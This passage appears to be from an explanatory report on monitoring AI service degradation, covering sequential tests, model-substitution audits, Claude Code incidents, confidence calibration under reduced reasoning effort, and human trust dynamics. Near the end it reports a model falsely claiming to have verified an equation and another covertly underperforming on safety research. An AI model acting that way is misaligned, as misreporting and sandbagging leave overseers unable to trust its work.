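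Li uses *anytime-valid* tests instead, which keep their error rate however often one looks. Such a test works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. In a simple version, an operator starts with a stake of 1 and bets that a system with a 5% error rate has slipped to 20%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842. If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

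$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 0.842 = 1,$$

so the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the system has in fact slipped to 80% accuracy before the bet starts, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 25 answers on average.

This protection makes small drops harder to detect. In Kotawala's analysis, anytime-valid testing roughly doubled the threshold. The stake also shrinks while the system works well, to less than a thousandth after 100 normal answers, and would then take a long time to recover if quality dropped. An operator can keep the stake from falling below 1, a method known as CUSUM, but false alarms then become inevitable and the threshold determines only how rare they are. Watching many signals at once makes false alarms more frequent. In a synthetic check in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), with thresholds set on only two healthy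 series, 12 signals watched together gave a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

All these methods work much better when the operator records the operating condition with each result. In the running example, the degraded state lowers overall accuracy only from 95% to 93.5%. Detecting that drop takes about 3,780 tasks per period, but an operator who can pick out the degraded requests needs only 73. Li found the same effect with a mild drop confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any budget tested, while one that tracked topics separately did.

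Many companies have a second model, the judge, mark the assistant's answers. The judge's provider may change that model too, and scores can then fall even though the assistant is as good as before. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly re-mark some of a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. Since the answers never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. This method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs with a real change of judge model.

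### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Other tests check whether the text still comes from the same source, regardless of its accuracy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes one in which the auditor collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a service, and the same number from a copy of the model known to be genuine. The test compares answers character by character and measures whether the two groups differ more from each other than answers within each group do. It doesn't require graded answers, so it works for tasks with no single right answer.

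In simulations, the test detected alterations such as quantization with a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 *endpoints*, the addresses at which companies offer a model, for four of Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11 of the endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. A flag means the output differs from the published model's, but not necessarily that it is worse. On a programming benchmark, the measured distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

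Some services also return the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, which allows a much cheaper test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, at a cost of about 14 cents per endpoint per year. They couldn't tell what had changed or whether quality had fallen, and two of the companies they asked declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned these probabilities.

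A provider that swaps the model on only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that settings such as the randomness of word choice or a default instruction also change the text that honest providers return. Once the thresholds allowed for such settings, Gao and colleagues' test and a later rank-based one had no power in a 200-request audit to detect a substitute on 10% of requests, the same share as in the running example.

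*API-TAIL* first adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, then counts individual replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce. On 26 endpoints that served the claimed model, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of replies came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The test never detected that substitute at 10% of replies and rarely did at 25%.

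*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. They can still compare a closed model's output today with its output last month, but an audit for substitution may not check for lower effort. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes changes of effort from its audit, on the grounds that a reseller who bills by the token makes no extra profit from them.

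### Length, speed and token counts

Response length and speed are easy to record, and a sudden change in either is a reason to run a proper test, but neither measures quality. A reply may come faster because the model did less reasoning or because the servers were less busy, and a shorter answer may be a better one. Signals that seem more closely related to quality can also fail. Kaplan compressed two small open-weight models and found that neither their confidence nor other easily obtained measures tracked the damage well enough to replace marking the answers.

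The thinking shown to the user is an even weaker clue. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained in reply to a user's complaint that a setting dated February 2026 hid the thinking from the screen but did not reduce it. Token counts in billing records are better evidence because they can reveal a lower effort level even when the text looks normal.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Three changes made Claude Code worse for some users in spring 2026. Anthropic published its account on 23 April.

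| Change | In force | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found it less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Word limit added to the instructions | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

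The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and the Cowork app. They did not affect the API, through which developers call the models directly, so anyone testing Claude that way would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's tests detected the first drop, showing slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits. Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen, and it announced the switch to medium within the product. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the notices clearer, but enough users objected that it reversed the decision.

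The second change was a bug. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, and ordinary tests never leave a session idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

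The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it contained. One bad result among many evaluations can be luck, but the same drop in two models makes luck less likely. If 3% means three percentage points, the original tests could easily have been too small to detect it.

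The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after the second ended. Each change reached a different set of users, so the episode looked from outside like one long, uneven decline.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier episode caused by server faults. The first fault, which misrouted some Sonnet 4 requests to long-context servers, began on 5 August 2025 and became much worse from 29 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

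A faulty setting introduced on 25 August caused the second bug. Some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question could include Thai characters, or code could contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days, and Sonnet 4 for eight days until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

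The third bug came from new code for choosing the next token, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. The code exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, which sometimes made the system discard the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic withdrew the code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' reports suggested that Opus 3 was affected too. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected by the second or third bug.

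Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

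### What each method would have caught

The entries below are inferences from how each method works, assuming that someone had run it through the affected product.

| Fault | Fixed tasks on a schedule | Comparison with earlier text | Length and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Yes, if the tasks were hard enough | Probably | Yes, fewer tokens |
| Repeated loss of reasoning | Only with an hour's pause in the task | Only with the same pause | Perhaps: usage limits ran out faster |
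| Word limit | Only with hundreds of tasks in four days | Probably | Yes, shorter replies |
| Misrouted requests | Not at first; possibly at the peak | Not at first; possibly at the peak | Unlikely |
| Corrupted text | By chance | By chance | Unlikely |
| Discarded best token | If it struck often enough | If it struck often enough | Unlikely |

A drop in quality is harder to detect when it affects a smaller share of requests, as it did early in the misrouting. Suppose accuracy fell from 95% to 80% on the misrouted requests. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.12 points, and detecting that would take more than half a million tasks per period. In the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, it would have fallen by 2.4 points, and detecting that would take about 1,600 tasks, all run within that hour. A provider can detect such drops far more easily by testing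 each group of servers separately, which no customer can do. For the corrupted text, a simple check for unexpected characters works better than any measure of accuracy, and Anthropic added such a check afterwards.

### Why complaints alone cannot settle the matter

Users noticed both declines before Anthropic's tests had explained them, so an operator who waits for a benchmark to confirm every complaint will react late. But users also complain when a system's quality hasn't changed. If 100,000 users each send 20 requests a week to a system that is right 95% of the time, about 7,500 of them will get three or more wrong answers in any given week, and some will conclude that the system has become worse.

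If a tenth of requests then fall into the degraded state, the number rises to about 13,700. An operator who counts complaints might see them nearly double. That is evidence of a problem, but news coverage of a supposed decline, an influx of new users or a move to harder tasks could have the same effect. And when routing is sticky, as it was in August 2025, a few users repeatedly get poor responses while everyone else reports no problems.

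A complaint is much more useful when it includes the prompt, the time and the settings. Anthropic credited users who posted reproducible examples with helping it find the faults of 2026. But rerunning each reported prompt once can make the service look repaired when nothing has changed, because users report the answers that went wrong. If the system has a 95% chance of getting each prompt right, about 95% of the reported failures will come out right the second time. A fair check is to run each reported prompt many times in the suspected condition and as many times in the normal one.

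## Confident answers produced with less reasoning

A user can't run several hundred test tasks to find out what state the system is in before relying on an answer. They have only the answer and sometimes the system's stated confidence. That confidence would protect them if it fell along with accuracy, from 95% in the running example's normal state to 80% in its degraded state. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that stated confidence often stays too high when a model reasons less, although on some tasks longer reasoning makes the model overconfident.

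### Models that reason and models that don't

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open-weight models trained to reason at length against ordinary versions built on the same base models. Each model answered sets of 1,000 questions and placed its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

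On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ordinary version of the Qwen2.5 model was right 71.8% of the time, but it gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of about 85% or 95%. Its calibration error was 0.129. A version trained to reason was right 72.7% of the time, used a wider range of confidence levels and had a calibration error of 0.042. The two versions were almost equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference in calibration.

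The paired models differ in their training as well as in how long they think, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when someone lowers the effort of a single model. Yoon and colleagues came closer to showing this in another test, which measured calibration at successive points in each model's reasoning. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. In one example, the model had the right answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, from the start, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and recovered when it ruled him out. A model that stops reasoning early may never consider the alternative answer.

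Prompting models to reason about their own confidence helped only a little, so an operator can't make up for low reasoning effort just by adding "how sure are you?" to the instructions.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide among commercial and open models, whose stated confidence averaged 88% overall. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 0.94 in five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 in the others. The models differ in more than reasoning, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

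### Effort levels within one model

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the effort setting. They asked models to forecast numbers, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025, and to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. A calibrated model's ranges would contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
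|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

The prompt fixes the stated confidence at 90%, so a model can express doubt only by widening its range. Opus 4.5 did not widen its ranges enough at low effort, and they missed the correct answer 35% of the time, compared with 27% at high effort. The gains from higher effort for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small enough to be noise, and GPT-5.1 shows no clear trend. Every model was overconfident at every effort level, so high effort at best reduced the overconfidence.

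Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found even worse overconfidence. They asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a 95% range for each. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Across the nine models with adjustable reasoning effort, effort made no significant difference to how often this happened, though it did affect some models' accuracy. For example, GPT-5.2's median error was 71% at low effort and 39% at medium.

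Low effort also changed which questions the models answered. At the lowest level, DeepSeek's reasoning model often used up its 2,000 thinking tokens before writing anything, so 89% of its replies were unusable. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of questions at low effort and answered all of them at high effort. The questions it answered at low effort tended to be easier, which made its accuracy at that level look better. An operator who compares effort levels should therefore count missing answers, or compare only questions that the model answered at both levels.

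### When longer reasoning makes a model too sure

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports models' confidence before and after they solved each problem. Solving the problem often improved calibration, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the AUC falling from 0.767 to 0.695.

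Questions with no determinate answer show the effect more clearly. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports that such questions were correctly recognized as undetermined 77% of the time with prompts for a direct answer and 62% of the time with prompts for the longest reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on control questions that did have an answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar pattern in that model, where higher effort often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. If an insurer's policy wording is ambiguous, the low-effort answer might be the more honest one.

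Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer an explanation they call hypothesis lock-in. A model commits to an answer in its first few words, and each later step builds on that answer. The argument becomes more consistent as it grows, and the model's confidence rises with that consistency even if the answer is wrong. Their proof assumes that the model never revises its first answer, but they concede that real models sometimes revise theirs.

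Their experiment doesn't support the theory. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 47 trick questions, and its calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with the heaviest. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning budget. These results can't both be true, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, which here would be more than 0.25.

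*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is another source for the claim that long reasoning causes overconfidence. The researchers showed models statements from the UN climate panel's reports and asked how much confidence the panel's scientists had expressed in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated that confidence more as its thinking budget grew. But the model was guessing the scientists' confidence rather than stating its own, so it could overestimate theirs and still know how often its guesses were right.

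The result can also depend on how one measures confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) covers models that read images as well as text. In most settings, reasoning worsened the calibration of the probabilities that models assigned to the words of their answers. For one model on maths problems, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But when confidence was measured by how often repeated attempts agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons. This is probably because a model that has reasoned its way to an answer assigns that answer a probability close to 1, even when another attempt might lead to a different one.

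The effect of extra reasoning on calibration seems to depend on whether it tests the first answer or only elaborates it. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration dropped when they removed the parts of the reasoning where a model explores alternatives and backtracks. An effort setting doesn't guarantee which kind of reasoning a model does, so an operator can't predict from the setting alone whether confidence will be too high. Evidence on current commercial models is limited, since few experiments vary the effort of one model and record both its accuracy and its stated confidence.

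### Lower numerical precision

Quantization can also widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, even if the model reasons just as much. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tests two very small models on multiple-choice questions and measures confidence as the probability a model gave to the letter it chose. At 16 bits, the smaller model had an average confidence of 68% and was right 49% of the time. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised its calibration error from 0.182 to 0.332, because its accuracy dropped while its confidence did not change. The larger model's error rose only from 0.240 to 0.284.

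*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) also found that average confidence changed little, though 4-bit models were usually slightly less confident. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that one form of 4-bit rounding did the most damage on questions the original model was already unsure about. These studies measured the model's internal probabilities, which may behave differently from a percentage the model writes in its answer. The models in *Bits or permutations?* are also far smaller than any commercial assistant, so its figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in one.

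### How an average hides the gap

Suppose now that the system in the running example says "95% sure" with every answer, whichever state it is in.

| State | Share of requests | Stated confidence | Answers that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Degraded | 10% | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| All requests | 100% | 95% | 93.5% | 1.5 points |

An operator who tests calibration on all requests together gets an error of 0.015 and would probably be pleased. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports best results of 0.12 to 0.13, from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet a user who relies on "95% sure" in the degraded state will get four times as many wrong answers as they expect.

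Recording the system's operating state with each result also reveals the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Among 100 answers produced in a degraded state and marked "95% sure", about 20 will be wrong where the operator expected 5, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large.

### A separate recalibration curve for each condition

A recalibration curve maps stated confidence to the share of answers that are right. To draw one, an operator collects graded answers, groups them by stated confidence and finds the accuracy of each group. If answers labeled "95% sure" are right 80% of the time, the curve maps 95% to 80%, and the product can show the user the corrected figure.

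A single curve for all requests would map "95% sure" to 93.5% in both states, which is no help to a user in the degraded state. Separate curves map it to 95% normally and 80% in the degraded state. When there are too few answers to estimate every level separately, the operator can fit a formula for each condition $c$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_c + b_c \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence, $p$ is the corrected figure, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are estimated from the marked answers. In the normal state, $a_c = 0$ and $b_c = 1$ leave the stated confidence unchanged. If $b_c$ is still 1 in the degraded state, lowering 95% to 80% requires $a_c$ to be about −1.56. The same correction lowers "99% sure" to 95% and "80% sure" to 46%. Those two values are extrapolations, which the operator should check against real answers before showing them to anyone.

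Hobor and colleagues used a method called *conformal prediction* to recalibrate their models' ranges separately for every combination of model, effort level and dataset. They set aside 30% of the answers and, for each one, divided the error in the model's estimate by the width of its range. They then chose a value $q$ at least as large as about 95% of these ratios, and made each new range the model's estimate plus or minus $q$ times the original width. If $q$ is 2.5, for instance, an estimate of 20% with a range of 18% to 22% gets a new range of 10% to 30%. For most combinations, the new ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but they could be too wide to be much use.

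This repair depends on several things:

- **Knowing the condition.** The operator must record the state of each request and recognise it when the next one arrives. This is easy for an effort level they set themselves and impossible for a server fault that nobody has discovered.
- **Enough marked answers.** With 100 degraded answers, the 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and with 400 by about 4. Collecting 400 from ordinary traffic means marking about 4,000 answers, since only a tenth are degraded. If the operator can produce the condition on purpose, 400 are enough. Hobor and colleagues flagged groups with fewer than 15 calibration answers, but a 95% guarantee from their formula needs at least 19.
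- **A match with actual use.** The curve applies to the model version, settings and kind of task that produced the marked answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to precision. It recalibrated each model at the precision that would serve users, and the error rate stayed below a 10% target at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Precision had more effect on the share of questions that the models answered at all.

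The number of groups grows quickly. Two models at three effort levels, with five levels of stated confidence, make 30 groups, which would require 3,000 marked answers at 100 per group. An operator might do better to draw separate curves only for the conditions that produced a clear drop in their own tests.

Recalibration doesn't improve discrimination, so the user still has to identify the one in five degraded answers that are wrong. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) warns that average calibration figures can hide a change in discrimination after quantization. The operator should therefore also measure AUC in each condition.

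When the operating condition is hidden, asking the same question several times can help. *Bits or permutations?* includes a test in which the small model answered each question with the options in four different orders. Averaging the four sets of probabilities cut the 4-bit version's calibration error from 0.332 to 0.087. Averaging lowered confidence when the answers disagreed, without anyone needing to know that the model was running at 4 bits. However, each answer requires four runs, which may outweigh the savings from using the 4-bit version.

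### What readers notice

Most assistants don't attach a percentage to their answers, so readers judge from the wording. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Readers who judge an answer by its length may not notice low effort. They may trust a low-effort answer less if it is shorter, but only because of its length. A fallback model may write longer answers than the model it replaces and gain trust it hasn't earned. An instruction to be brief, like the one Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026, could lower trust in answers that are just as good.

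In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence, and people judged answers more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the model's overall accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording this way can protect users of a degraded model only if the model's internal confidence falls too. If it stays high, as it did in the 4-bit models, the wording will lead people to trust the model too much.

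How a system phrases its uncertainty also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person expressions, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less likely to agree with the system and more likely to answer correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal expressions, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

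Leaving out expressions of confidence does not stop people from relying too much on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not they contained words of certainty. People therefore treat a degraded answer in plain, fluent prose much like a normal one. Numerical confidence ratings can also mislead people, at least at first. In the opening trials of an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people judged 62% of an overconfident AI's wrong answers to be correct.

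### What a model can report about its own state

A model's answer could in principle include a notice that it was produced with less reasoning than usual. How detailed that notice can be depends on the information the model receives with the request.

- **Effort.** Claude models receive the effort level along with the request, so the information is there to report. But a model may "know" the setting without knowing what a higher one would have found.
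- **Context.** A model that works from a summary of the conversation can say so if the summary is labelled as one. It can't list what the summary left out, such as a customer's penicillin allergy.
- **Model and hardware.** A fallback model may have no sign that it is a substitute unless the software tells it. Rounded weights and faulty servers change the calculation itself, and nothing in the text the model receives would reveal them.

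None of the experiments above tests whether a model can correctly report that its effort or context was reduced. Until someone tests this, an operator should check the setting in the software that controls it rather than rely on the model's report.

Models' judgments about a task may still be useful. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated themselves on several scales, including confidence, ability and effort. On average across models, effort ratings predicted performance better than confidence ratings and were less optimistic. The difference was larger on hard tasks, where stated confidence remained poorly calibrated even in large models. An operator could record these ratings and test whether they change with the effort setting, although they are not reports of that setting.

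A model can also misreport its finished work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a case in which the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not and the script had been given the expected result. The case came from coding work inside OpenAI, where the model often runs at the highest effort levels, so false reports are not confined to low effort. OpenAI also reran past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and estimated that it would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misreport completed work about 30% less often.

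A newer model may admit ignorance less often than the one it replaces. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have finished a task less often than earlier models. But when asked factual questions it must answer from memory, it declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. An operator who treated "I don't know" as a warning sign with the older model would get fewer warnings after the upgrade.

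### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company's models should behave. The 2025 versions tell the model to express doubt when doing so would or should change what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. They rank a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer. They also tell the model not to mislead users by leaving things out.

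Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be calibrated and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It also says that if Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, rather than hand over deliberately weaker work while implying that this is the best it can do.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this.

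Both sets of rules concern what the model does knowingly. A model that a developer has set to low effort isn't deceiving anyone by thinking less, and it can't disclose a loss of precision that it can't detect. But it can avoid claiming checks it never made. If the insurer's assistant has read the summary of a policy but not its exclusions, it can say so, and the claims handler will know to check the exclusions. An operator can instruct the assistant to list the documents it opened and the checks it skipped, then compare a sample of those lists with the software's log of the assistant's actions.

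## How people's trust responds when reliability changes

When neither the answer nor the software shows that a system is degraded, users can still learn from whether its answers turn out to be right. Researchers usually test this by giving people a simple task and an automatic aid, then changing how often the aid is right. Most people adjust their trust, but late and unevenly. They react strongly to a run of errors, often miss a moderate decline in reliability, and may keep distrusting a system after it has recovered.

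### Failures move trust more than successes

Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, had 21 people play quality inspectors in a factory that makes drinking glasses. An automatic monitor showed a red light to flag a glass as faulty. The inspectors saw only the light, decided whether to pass or examine the glass, learned whether it was faulty, and rated their trust in the monitor. They worked through four blocks of 30 glasses and knew that each block used a different monitor. The first monitor was always right. The other three, in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

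By the end of each block, average trust matched the order of the monitors' accuracy almost perfectly. Trust took 20 to 26 glasses to reach that point with the three imperfect monitors. On a scale from 0 to 1, one failure lowered trust by 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Successes raised trust much less, and the gain levelled off at about 0.2 after four in a row.

Trust fell steadily with the 70% monitor but not with the 80% one, so Yu and colleagues suggest that the minimum accuracy needed to keep users' trust is between 70% and 80%. This estimate is rough because the study had only 21 participants. The degraded state in the running example is 80% reliable, which is near the level where trust held up, so a user could continue working in that state without becoming suspicious.

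Other experiments show the same asymmetry. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports it for 75 people who used an automatic aid in a picture-memory task. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, people worked with a robot on five batteries. Trust in a reliable robot rose clearly only between the first and second batteries, while trust in an unreliable one fell between most consecutive batteries. *The Development of Overtrust* describes a simulated four-week trip during which a robot fed the participant's pet. Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 10 over three good weeks, then dropped to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned in the fourth.

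Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. In the running example, a wrong answer is four times as likely in the degraded state as in the normal one (20% against 5%), while a right answer is only slightly less likely (80% against 95%). The user therefore learns much more about the system's state from a wrong answer than from a right one.

Yu and colleagues also found that failures reduced trust less as people gained experience with a monitor, an effect they call the inertia of trust. Their participants saw at most 30 glasses per monitor. The trust of someone who has used an assistant every day for a year may be even harder to change, but the experiment was too short to test this.

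### Reliability that rises or falls over 300 trials

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, studied slower changes in reliability. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour was more common. The split was 51 to 49, so most people needed the recommendation they got from an automatic aid. Each participant did this 300 times, in six blocks of 50, and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten trials. For 45 people the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten points, and for 53 it rose from 50% to 100%. Everyone knew that the aid's accuracy might vary between blocks, but nobody learned whether any particular answer was right.

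Trust fell in both groups, even though the aid got better for one of them. The group whose aid got worse kept trusting it at first, and then their trust declined. The group whose aid improved still had low trust in it when it had become perfect. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time, and their trust rose as it improved. Low initial reliability is therefore a likely reason why the improving aid in the first experiment never regained people's trust, although the researchers ran the two experiments separately and the 70% group also spent half its trials with a perfect aid.

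*Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, a post from the researchers' lab at Dalhousie University, offers an explanation. People who decide early that an aid is useless stop checking it, so without feedback they can't find out that it has improved. The same could happen to an employee whose AI assistant is less reliable than usual during their first week with it.

People's behaviour can also change when their reported trust doesn't. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the colour task with 80 people, who now gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. Reported trust stayed flat in both groups. But when the aid's answer differed from theirs, people switched to it more often as the aid improved, by about two percentage points per block, and less often as it got worse, by about three.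 Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

This may not mean that participants noticed how reliable the aid was. An aid that is often wrong will more often contradict something a person saw clearly, and people can reject such advice one case at a time. This is mildly good news for the insurer, because a claims handler who knows the policies may catch some bad answers during a degraded state without realising that the assistant has become worse, though they would catch fewer on unfamiliar policies.

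In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 people the right answer after every trial, but this feedback did not make trust follow the aid's reliability up or down. First impressions lasted through 250 trials. The group that began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout the experiment, even though by the last block its aid was right only half the time and the other group's was always right.

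### How quickly people notice an unannounced change

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships on a map with an automatic aid, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the probability that the aid would be right next time. This estimate is more exact than an answer to a general question such as "can I trust this system?", which may be too vague to show what people have learned. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one condition, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. The students' estimates moved towards the true figure, but they lagged behind it and never quite reached it.

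In one of the experiments the aid was right 90% of the time for 40 ships, got worse for the next 40 and then returned to 90%. Strickland and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each person's estimates. Among people whose estimates clearly favoured one model, the share who seemed not to learn at all depended on the size of the drop:

| Reliability during the drop | People best described as not learning |
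|---|---|
| 30% | 4% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 70% | 47% |

The fall from 90% to 70% is the closest match to the running example, and 47% of the people who experienced it showed no sign of noticing. That figure may be too high, because each group had only about 20 such people and a small change is harder for a model to detect in noisy estimates.

The model that did best overall assumes that people correct their estimate a little after each answer:

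$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(g - r_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r$ is the estimated reliability, $g$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The model has two such estimates, one slow and one fast. A person normally reports the slow estimate and switches to the fast one when the gap between them passes a threshold.

In one group, the average values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 31 percentage points for the threshold. If someone with these values starts at 95%, sees two wrong answers and then a right one, the model gives:

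| Event | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answer | 92% | 62% | 92% |
| Wrong answer | 89% | 40% | 40% |
| Right answer | 90% | 61% | 90% |

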